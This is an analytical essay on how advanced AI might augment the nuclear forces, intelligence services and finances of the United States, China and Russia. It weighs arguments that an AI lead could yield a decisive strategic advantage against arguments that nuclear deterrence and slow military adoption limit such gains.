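# How advanced AI could strengthen the strategic instruments of existing great powers

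## The instruments of great powers and the logic of nuclear stability

A great power is a state that can project military and economic power well beyond its own region. The clearest examples are the United States, China and Russia, which hold the world's three largest nuclear arsenals. Each also has large intelligence services and a great deal of money. These assets long predate modern artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts disagree about how much AI adds to them and whether the additions make nuclear war more or less likely.

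AI augments an instrument when it gets more output, speed or accuracy from assets that a state already owns. Suppose an agency has ten imaging satellites, but only enough analysts to look properly at one picture in fifty. Software that screens the other forty-nine augments the agency without adding a satellite. A new instrument gives a state a kind of power it never had, as the atomic bomb did in 1945. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal allows that AI could lead to new instruments too, since companies that reached superintelligence, a hypothetical AI better than humans in every field, might devise entirely new weapons. The boundary between the two is not sharp, because software that located every hidden submarine from existing sensor data would only augment those sensors, yet its effect could be as large as that of a new weapon.

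Using AI to augment existing strategic instruments tends to favour states that already have them, but having them isn't enough. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that militaries gain from a technology mostly by working it into training, doctrine and routine, and less often by inventing it. If so, a state with the best AI models and a large arsenal could still take years to gain much from combining them.

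### Warheads, intelligence and money

Nuclear forces consist of warheads, the means of delivering them (missiles, submarines and aircraft), and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kristensen and Korda (2026) put the world's usable stockpile at about 9,745 warheads in January 2026. The United States and Russia held around 83 per cent of them. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all American or Russian, were on high alert, ready for use at short notice. AI already contributes to many NC3 systems. Kristensen and Korda assume it mainly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, though secrecy makes this hard to check.

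Intelligence services collect information through human agents, intercepted communications and imagery, and try to interpret it. Nuclear strategy depends heavily on them because a state can't attack weapons it can't find. Their record on China shows how hard it can be even to count warheads. According to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s. An attacker would face the harder task of knowing where each missile was at a particular hour.

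Money is the most flexible of the three instruments and the slowest to take effect. It includes tax revenue, borrowing and official reserves, which are the foreign currency assets and gold that a central bank or treasury holds. Governments keep reserves largely to pay for imports and steady their currencies, so reserves are not readily available for defence. Military spending builds power more directly. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reports a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States. But spending is slow to produce weapons. Kristensen and Korda report that the American Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost projection. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule.

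AI adds a further complication because much of the relevant money is private. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. By May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity in AI clusters and China had 15 per cent. That left about 10 per cent for all other countries, including Russia, despite its large nuclear arsenal.

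### Second strike and stability between two states

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from acting by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. Between nuclear powers, the ability to carry out that threat has to survive the opponent's best attempt to eliminate it.

Suppose two states, A and B, each have 100 single-warhead missiles in 100 fixed silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80% chance of destroying it. If A fires all its missiles at B's silos, about 20 of B's missiles survive, enough to wreck A's largest cities, and A has none left. An attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and command systems rather than its cities is called a counterforce strike. The ability to retaliate after absorbing such a strike is called a second-strike capability. Because A and B both have this capability, neither can attack without being destroyed in return, a condition known as mutual assured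 destruction.

A country's ability to retaliate restrains nuclear threats against it as well as attacks. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a nuclear threat is hard to believe when the target can answer with a devastating strike of its own, because carrying out the threat would be irrational.

Technology can change the quantities that the nuclear balance depends on. If B has N missiles in silos, A aims k warheads at each, and each warhead succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the expected number of surviving missiles is N(1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose each side has 100 single-warhead missiles and p is 0.8. If A fires all its missiles, one at each silo, 20 of B's missiles are expected to survive. If A instead puts three warheads on every missile, it can aim two warheads at each silo using only 67 missiles. The expected number of survivors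 drops to 4, and A still has 33 missiles with which to threaten B's cities. If B fired those four missiles in reply and A's missile defence stopped half of them, two would get through. Whether two or four missiles are enough to deter A depends on A's leaders and can't be calculated.

Real states make the attacker's task harder by hiding some of their nuclear weapons. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries a nuclear missile, survives by moving, and a ballistic missile submarine survives by staying concealed at sea. Suppose B has 50 mobile launchers instead of its silos, and A fires one warhead at each launcher it can locate, with the same four-in-five chance of destroying it. If A can locate a tenth of the launchers at the moment of attack, about 46 survive. If it can locate nine-tenths, about 14 survive, even though only A's intelligence has improved. Better intelligence of this kind is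 the main way AI could change the nuclear balance without anyone building a warhead, and B might not know how many of its launchers A can locate.

Strategic stability has two parts. The first, crisis stability, holds when neither side has a strong incentive to strike first during a confrontation. In the original example, both sides could safely wait. Once A can destroy 96 of 100 silos, B's leaders have to worry that they will lose nearly all their silo-based missiles if they wait, so they may fire early. A's leaders can guess this, which gives them a reason to fire even earlier. This can happen even if neither government wants a war. Kristensen and Korda describe the same pressure in real arsenals, where one missile with several warheads can destroy missiles in as many as ten silos, so leaders in a crisis may feel pushed to launch before they lose their best weapons.

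Arms-race stability, the other part, holds when neither side has a strong incentive to build more weapons. It is missing here too, because B needs 500 silos to get back to 20 surviving missiles against two warheads per silo. A would then need 1,000 warheads to cover them instead of 200, and B can foresee that. A cheaper remedy for B is launch on warning, which means firing on sensor evidence of an attack before any warhead has landed. This would ease the arms race by sparing B the cost of 400 more silos and their missiles, but it could make a crisis worse because a false alarm could start the war.

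On one reading, China's build-up looks much like B's predicament. China had about 290 warheads in 2019, mostly on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Since 2020 it has built some 320 new silos and, according to the Pentagon, has begun building a launch-on-warning capability. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that the chief motive is fear that the force would not survive American counterforce weapons and missile defences. Some American officials and analysts see a more ambitious aim, such as parity or coercing neighbours. Fear for the force's survival seems the better explanation of why the build-up started, partly because it fits a wider pattern. Kristensen and Korda write that protecting second-strike capability is perhaps the most important reason any nuclear-armed state modernises. China could still find other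 uses for the weapons once it has them. If Zhang is right that the size of China's force will depend heavily on what Washington builds, China could respond with more warheads to AI that improved American counterforce, or that Beijing merely believed had done so.

### Arms control in late 2026

Treaties used to remove some of this guesswork. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Its expiry also ended the official declarations that showed outsiders what each side had deployed.

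In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year, without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently let the deadline pass without a reply. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association, which had heard similar promises since 2019, responded with some weariness in *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

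When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) judges the outcome useful but "woefully insufficient", noting that the same three states have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The Association is an advocacy group, but no negotiations had begun by December, which supports its judgment.

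The wider treaty system is in no better shape. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges its non-nuclear members not to acquire nuclear arms and its nuclear members to pursue disarmament. Its 191 parties review it every five years. In May 2026 they failed for the third time running to agree on an outcome document, after disputes over Iran's nuclear programme blocked a last-minute compromise. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the first draft's reference to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons was missing from the fourth and last draft.

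China's arsenal is the main reason why a revived US–Russian treaty might no longer be enough. China has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon still expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, although it reports that production slowed in 2024. The common projection of 1,500 by 2035 deserves less weight than Schwartz and Horowitz give it when they repeat it as the current trajectory. It comes from the Pentagon's 2022 report to Congress, and Kristensen and colleagues note that the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports all left it out. It appears to extend the growth between 2019 and 2023 in a straight line, and reaching it would require China to produce new fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a warhead. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half of the present US stockpile, so the common description of China, Russia and the United States as three nuclear "peers"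 overstates China's arsenal.

### What AI can do now, and where opinions divide

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now write and run software, interpret documents and images, and carry out long tasks as agents with little supervision. According to Kimball (2026) in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, leading technologists warned in July 2026 that the automation of AI research might be close. Segal notes that the US military was already using Anthropic's model Claude to support its operations in Iran. The most important weakness of these models for nuclear affairs is that they can sound confident when they are wrong.

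People who accept all of this still disagree about what will follow. Some think a large enough lead in AI would give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Others reply that a few surviving warheads deter as well as they ever did, and that armed forces absorb new technology slowly. Perry World House extends the point about slow adoption, arguing that agreements reached now could still shape how militaries use AI.

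Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, fears that AI will shorten the time for human judgment and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its record warrants. Some analysts, however, expect certain uses of AI, such as better warning, to make crises safer. This debate is separate from whether AI gives any state an advantage, since AI could leave the balance of power roughly where it is and still make an accidental war more likely.

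Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

- Can AI find mobile launchers and submarines reliably enough, and all at once, to threaten a second strike?
- Does it make nuclear warning more accurate, or does it mainly make decisions faster?
- Do leaders with AI advice, or facing automated threats, move closer to nuclear use?
- How much does it add to what intelligence services can learn about a rival's forces and intentions?
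- Can a government with large reserves buy its way to AI-based power, or are chips, skilled people and private companies the tighter limit?

A clear answer to one of these questions would still leave open the political question of whether governments and their rivals can agree on limits to such uses and keep to them.

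## The view that a large AI lead could give one power a decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage goes well beyond ordinary military superiority. American conventional forces are far stronger than North Korea's, but Washington can't simply dictate terms to Pyongyang, because it might lose a city in a war. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, defines the advantage strictly, as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. The lead required is smaller for a government prepared to lose a city or two.

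People who think AI could give one power a decisive advantage see two ways this could happen. AI might become so much better than human scientists that it invents weapons nobody else can counter, or it might only make known weapons much cheaper to design and build.

### Decades of weapons research in a few years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that an AI lead could prove decisive through new weapons in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves into superintelligence. The leading state would then have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, some of them on weapons, and could do decades of military research in a few years. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence would therefore become a lead of decades in military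 technology. If AI improved itself fast enough, Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of months could be decisive.

Aschenbrenner compares a large AI lead to the US-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's weapons and sensors were 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

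The analogy works for conventional war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner also cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defences reportedly stopped 99% of some 300 missiles. Israel could absorb the remaining three or so because they carried conventional explosives, but three nuclear warheads could have destroyed three cities. His claim about nuclear deterrence therefore has to rest on separate predictions that better sensors will find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones will sabotage nuclear forces from within, and robot factories will produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He says little about how anyone would engineer these things.

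Superintelligence has not arrived, so nobody can yet test the core of the argument. Some of Leopold Aschenbrenner's nearer-term forecasts have done well. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a review in which the AI model Claude did most of the analysis, found in March that investment in AI infrastructure was ahead of his predictions and the government response was behind them. He correctly expected competition with China to intensify, but did not foresee that Chinese companies would innovate independently, or that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would stay close to the frontier.

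This last mistake matters a good deal for Aschenbrenner's argument. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which an analyst interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) called the best open-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate that these models trail the American frontier by four months, well short of the one to three years in Aschenbrenner's main scenario. To gain a decisive advantage from so small a lead, the United States would need AI to improve itself very quickly and China to fall behind while it did.

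Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a large AI lead could give one power a decisive advantage. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader's advantage may grow until others find it hard to catch up. The size of the lead may also be hard to judge from outside. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites Sputnik in 1957 and the surprise over the Chinese company DeepSeek as cases in which a great power misjudged a rival's progress. Comparing released models can't establish the size of the lead, because a state or company might not release its best system.

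### Six requirements for a disarming strike

Pimpale's version of this view doesn't require superintelligence. He imagines AI agents in the mid-2030s that can do most office work, programming and engineering design, while people do the rest. Progress in software is ahead of his schedule. He expected models to complete multi-day tasks on their own in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. He concedes that their grasp of physical objects is weaker.

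Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things that an attacker would have to achieve together, and suggests how a state with a large AI lead might manage each:

1. **Suppress launch on warning.** Missiles launched from nearby submarines on low trajectories would leave the defender about ten minutes to react, and cyberattacks might delay or confuse the warning.
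2. **Destroy the submarines.** The attacker has to find every missile submarine at sea and sink them all within minutes. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar and laser satellites to detect them, and underwater drones to follow them.
3. **Destroy the mobile launchers.** The same radar satellites would look for these on land.
4. **Destroy the silos.** Their positions are known, but it takes almost a direct hit to be sure of destroying one.
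5. **Intercept whatever survives.** Pimpale proposes tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.
6. **Overcome the nuclear taboo.** Leaders have been reluctant to kill millions of people even when they might have gained from it. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might reduce the deaths to tens of thousands.

According to his longer analysis, a missile that typically lands within 50 metres of its target could destroy a hardened silo with a 5-kiloton warhead. If the typical error fell to between 10 and 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. Some short- and medium-range missiles already have 50-metre accuracy, but no intercontinental missile does.

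Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has kept these requirements out of reach. This is most convincing for missile defence, where engineers have understood the main components since the 1980s. It is less convincing for submarines, because he acknowledges that radar from space can detect a submarine's wake only in certain conditions and that lasers need clear weather. He judges that the means of disrupting launch on warning depend less on AI than anything else on the list does. The taboo depends on what leaders are willing to do, which cheaper weapons might or might not change.

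The requirements also conflict. Pimpale's most feasible scenario is a surprise attack in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and mobile launchers are in their garrisons, so the attacker would need to find only a few submarines at sea. But he also says that missile defence makes the whole plan viable, and nobody can hide tens of thousands of interceptors. A rival that watched them go into orbit could send its launchers out on patrol and keep more submarines at sea, so it would no longer be the unprepared target the plan assumes.

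### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale compares attack and defence using the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to neutralise each dollar the other spends on weapons. Suppose state A leads in AI and wants to be able to stop state B's missiles. B can add a missile for $1 million, but A needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, so A spends $10 for each of B's dollars and B can always afford to restore its deterrent. Pimpale then supposes that AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, while B, without comparable AI, still pays $1 million per missile. A now spends only 10 cents for each of B's dollars, so B falls further behind with each missile it adds.

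But interceptors often miss. Pimpale estimates that the current US interceptor succeeds 55% of the time. If failures are independent, four interceptors fired at one warhead would have about a 96% chance of destroying it. The table shows how much A would have to spend in response if B spent $1 billion on 1,000 new single-warhead missiles.

| Price of one interceptor | One interceptor per missile | Four interceptors per missile |
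|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| $1 million | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $100,000 | $100 million | $400 million |

The example depends on a hundredfold fall in price, although Pimpale's general forecast is that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. With a tenfold fall, the two sides would break even only if every interceptor worked. Even at $100,000 per interceptor, A could lose its advantage if B put three warheads on every missile and A had to stop them separately. A would then need 12 interceptors per missile and would spend $1.2 billion against B's $1 billion. At a 96% success rate, around 40 of the 1,000 single-warhead missiles would still get through. For this reason, Pimpale doesn't expect missile defence to stop an intact arsenal. It would instead be used against the few dozen missiles that survived a first strike.

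He also estimates that putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost about $20 billion, half for launch and half for the interceptors. That is small beside an annual US defence budget of over $800 billion, but the launch figure assumes that future rockets will carry a kilogram into orbit for $100. At the current price of about $1,600, launch alone would cost $160 billion, which would still be affordable over several years.

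The larger problem is that satellites keep moving, and only those near the launch site at the right moment can reach a missile while its engines are burning. Pimpale assumes that A needs 10,000 interceptors in orbit to stop one missile, and 100,000 to stop ten fired together from the same place. At his prices, each additional missile in such a salvo costs A about $2 billion. A submarine can fire roughly one missile a minute, so a single surviving boat could exploit this. Pimpale acknowledges the problem and answers that A could afford a larger constellation, but the cost-exchange ratio for this kind of attack still strongly favours B.

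### Where the savings would have to come from

Pimpale supports his cost forecast with the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and sales, legal work and administration take another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% is the direct cost of what they sell, including technicians, materials, purchased components and some engineering.

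If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To cut total costs tenfold, the companies would also have to cut their direct costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

Pimpale reasonably replies that purchased components also contain a lot of engineering labour. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over few units. He expects further savings in defence work, where security clearances and paperwork raise costs. But mass production would spread the design cost over more units whether or not AI did the designing. Once a factory is making 100,000 interceptors, materials and manufacturing are likely to make up most of the price of each one. The launch companies'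 accounts give little reason to think that AI agents without better robots would make materials and manufacturing ten times cheaper.

Pimpale's estimate for ground-based interceptors has the same weakness. Each American interceptor costs about $70 million, and he thinks AI could bring this down to about $3 million. But he also thinks an efficient private company could build one for a quarter of today's price without AI, so a rival might make that saving too. Each interceptor also needs a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials. If every interceptor kept its own silo, the combined cost would fall less than fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million. He therefore proposes grouping interceptors in batteries that share the cost of construction.

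There are also limits to how much AI could speed up a weapons programme. Pimpale cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you can't accelerate limits how much faster the whole can go. If physical tests take up a fifth of a programme, even infinitely fast design work makes it at most five times faster. He also concedes that mass production relies on know-how that factory workers may never have written down, and that rockets can launch only so often. He estimates that missile defences would take three to five years to build once the AI was good enough. His case is probably weakest on whether factories, materials and testing would become the bottleneck, which he calls an open question.

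### AI as a scientist and planner

In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) start instead with what governments do and ask which of those functions AI could improve. They focus on scientific discovery, planning and coordination, and situational awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating events), drawing partly on interviews with senior figures in US national security. In their view, general advances in technology and economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. For example, the marine chronometer, built for commercial navigation, let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

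Pruet and colleagues use submarines as their example for scientific discovery. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the field would advance by a century at the old rate by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. The navy would be sending out submarines designed to hide from sensors that were many decades out of date. The tenfold figure is an illustrative assumption, and Pruet and colleagues decline to forecast whether or when it will happen. Frontier models have already made discoveries in mathematics and physics, as Pimpale notes, but a submarine detector, unlike a proof, needs sea trials.

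A less familiar argument is that a power could gain a decisive advantage by using AI to plan further ahead than its rival. Suppose power B's planners can reliably foresee the consequences of four decisions in a row, and power A's can foresee eight. A could leave open a supply route that looks safe to B but strands B's forces at the sixth decision, and B wouldn't see the trap until it was too late. A's advantage appears suddenly, once it can plan far enough ahead to set such traps and B can't plan far enough ahead to avoid them, rather than growing smoothly with the quality of A's AI. This seems plausible for logistics or a conventional campaign. It is harder to see how better planning alone would neutralize a nuclear arsenal, since B could still retaliate after falling into the trap.

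Pruet and colleagues are much less certain than Aschenbrenner. None of their interviewees claimed to be able to predict how AI will affect security, and they treat a decisive advantage as one possibility that AI companies should help governments assess.

### Leverage without a strike

Most people who hold this view think the ability to carry out a nuclear attack would be enough to give the leading state a decisive advantage, and they don't expect it to launch one. Pimpale argues that a state able to disarm its rivals could credibly threaten to win almost any war, so other governments would give way in disputes over trade, territory or alliances.

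The weaker state, B, would back down without a fight only if it knew about A's advantage. A could demonstrate the capability openly, but B would then start work on countermeasures. If A kept it secret, B would have less chance to prepare but no reason to concede. Pimpale responds that a state with better AI could defeat each countermeasure faster than its rival could produce the next. That may be true of software, but it is less obviously true of tunnels, decoys and extra submarines, which the defender may be able to build while the attacker is still testing a response.

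A state might also get its way without being able to disarm its rivals. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, which assumes rapid AI progress but is more cautious about its effects, describes a leading state that makes a series of limited demands, each too small to justify nuclear war. Amodei similarly doubts that a democracy would use nuclear weapons against an invading drone swarm, even one with a good chance of conquering it, and an attacker might count on that. This would be dangerous for the attacker because nobody knows where a rival's threshold lies. The essay points out that a rival's leader may tolerate a great deal and then overreact to something minor.

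The same essay concludes that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could use the time its weapons give it to make them harder to destroy. Russia has a far larger arsenal but hardly any AI industry, so Pimpale expects it to decline into irrelevance without a military defeat. Smaller nuclear powers would be the most exposed. This position is more persuasive than Aschenbrenner's because it doesn't require a short lead to overcome a large and adaptable nuclear force. But it may underrate Russia. Pimpale assumes that Russia will have to use open-weight models several years behind the frontier. If the best of them are only about four months behind, Russia's main shortage would be the computing capacity to run them at scale.

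### What a lagging state could do

The simplest response is to build more weapons and keep more of them on alert. Pimpale thinks this would work for a while, since nuclear missiles are a well-understood technology that doesn't need advanced AI. It might fail later if the leader could counter each new missile for less than it cost to build. He also considers weapons designed to spread as much fallout as possible, which a desperate state could set off on its own soil without a missile. He regards these as a last resort, since they would kill mainly the state's own people and alarm every neutral country.

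A lagging state could also try to close the gap in AI by stealing the leader's methods, restricting its supply of chips or sabotaging its systems. These measures have to come early, because an attack on the leader's data centres won't remove satellites and interceptors it has already built.

The remaining option is a deal, which Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer once its victory in the race is clear. It would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept rules on safety and the spread of weapons. Pimpale is more doubtful about the terms, because a leader that expected to be stronger next year would want more than its present strength could justify, perhaps including natural resources, access to markets or claims in space. The weaker state would also have to trust the leader not to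 make further demands later. One remedy he suggests is collateral, such as missile designs or AI models that the leader would forfeit to its rival if it broke the agreement. A government that still hoped to win outright seems unlikely to agree to this.

A lagging state's choice among these options may depend on how suddenly it expects to lose its deterrent. Pruet and colleagues reason that if AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker side does better to wait, because an attack would harm it more than falling a little further behind. If it expects a sudden and decisive loss, an early attack on its rival's AI programme becomes more attractive. The weaker side would have to judge this with poor information about the leader's progress, so it might attack to prevent an advantage that the leader would never have gained.

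## The view that nuclear deterrence and slow adoption will limit the gains

Many specialists expect AI to make armies and economies much stronger but doubt that it will let one great power dominate the others. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued this in *Foreign Affairs* and then at length in a November 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In their view, a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can limit what its rivals gain from other advantages. Research on how armed forces change also suggests that those advantages will probably arrive more slowly than the AI models do.

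### Three ways to defeat a second strike

Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three ways for a state to defeat a rival's second strike. It could destroy the rival's whole arsenal in what strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so that the order to retaliate never reached the weapons. Or it could intercept the missiles the rival fired back. AI might help with all three, for instance by spotting launchers in satellite images, finding flaws in the rival's networks or telling real warheads from decoys.

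A has almost no room for error in destroying B's arsenal, because a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Suppose B has 100 mobile launchers and six submarines on patrol, and A has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the failures are independent, the chance of destroying all 106 is 0.99¹⁰⁶, or about 34%. At 99.9% it rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk that something survives to retaliate. Real failures wouldn't be independent, because a decoy that fools A's software once will probably fool it many times. That makes complete success more likely than 34%, but a failure could leave dozens of weapons intact. A would also have to hit everything within minutes or hours, before B could move or fire what was left.

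Disabling B's command is hard because states build in so many backups. American NC3 has more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Even cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter for the same purpose, though accounts differ on whether Moscow ever fully deployed it, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Winter-Levy thinks AI could most plausibly help A here through a cyberattack, mainly by delaying B's response while A hunted for the missiles. But A would probably need access to B's networks long beforehand, and if B discovered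 the intrusion, it might conclude that an attack was coming.

Interception has the longest record of disappointment. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's, though Pimpale, as we saw, expects AI to cut such costs steeply. B could also deliver its weapons in other ways. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon asks why a state couldn't smuggle in small nuclear devices if traffickers can smuggle huge volumes of drugs across a border.

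A could combine the three methods, so each one would not have to work almost perfectly. If a first strike destroyed 95% of B's 300 missiles and defences stopped 80% of the remaining 15, only three would get through. However, many of the surviving missiles would probably be on submarines, which can fire from directions that the defences don't cover well, so the defences might stop fewer than 80% of them.

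A would also have to trust both percentages without having tested them together. It can test a sensor or an interceptor, but it can't rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent, and a practice cyberattack on B's actual NC3 might look like the start of a war. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds of warheads based on that belief. Fearon doubts that anyone could even estimate the odds for an operation with thousands of untried steps. This is the best argument for expecting deterrence to last, because better AI doesn't let A test the whole operation. It can run better simulations, but they would still depend on what A knew about systems that B keeps secret.

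How close to perfect an attacker's first strike must be is partly a political question. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so it is worth being able to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible. On that view, AI could be valuable even if it left a first strike well short of perfect. Fearon guesses that better odds alone would rarely tempt a leader to attack, because few political prizes are worth the risk. That seems right in peacetime, but it is less reassuring once a leader believes that war is coming anyway.

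### Whether the defender can keep up

B would take countermeasures while A prepared, and many of them, such as netting, decoys and faster launchers, need no advanced AI. AI may also help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thinks it could improve deception enough to act as a "fog of war machine". Fearon adds that B can make its choices random. If a commander picks a launcher's next hiding place by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't predict it. This doesn't help if A's sensors can follow the launcher there.

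Defenders don't always adapt in time. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green on the 1960s to the 1980s, when the Soviet navy was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them. The US Navy became better at tracking them than most people realise, though never good enough for a splendid first strike.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's conclusion therefore depends on whether AI gives A new capabilities faster than B can respond. They accept that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, could leave B exposed for a time. Winter-Levy also points out that B would almost certainly notice new interceptors or sensors, but might not notice if A's software suddenly got much better at interpreting data that A already collected. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's confidence that B can respond in time is well founded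 for programmes that need factories and launch sites, but much less so for software improvements.

### Wealth without control

Winter-Levy's main example of the limits on a stronger power is the United States and Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet the United States can't dictate to Russia on matters Russia cares enough about, because Russia can always respond by raising the risk of nuclear war.

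Fearon compares the contest between two conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. Between nuclear powers it becomes more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before it had nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to deter an invasion, but now it can deter one alone. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over the North at 1,000 to one, which has given them little influence over the issues the North's government cares most about. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, its ratio to Russia's would be 150 to one, still far smaller than the Korean ratio.

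These examples show that wealth doesn't overcome a secure arsenal, but Pimpale disputes that arsenals would stay secure against AI, and the examples don't settle that. Even if arsenals stay secure, a large lead in AI could still be worth a great deal in trade, alliances and wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Nuclear threats are most believable when a state's territory or the survival of its government is at stake. Moscow's nuclear weapons didn't stop the United States from agreeing in 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine while Ukraine was fighting Russia.

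Winter-Levy also doubts that a state would use a decisive capability if it had one. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept it. But the American arsenal was small then, so this is only modest evidence about what a government would do if it could disarm its rival completely.

### How armed forces absorb a technology

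The other reason to expect modest gains is that military organisations can be slow to change. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argued that a state adopting a new way of fighting needs both enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change its recruitment, training and operations to suit it. His adoption-capacity theory implies that a rich state can fall behind a poorer one that finds it easier to reorganise.

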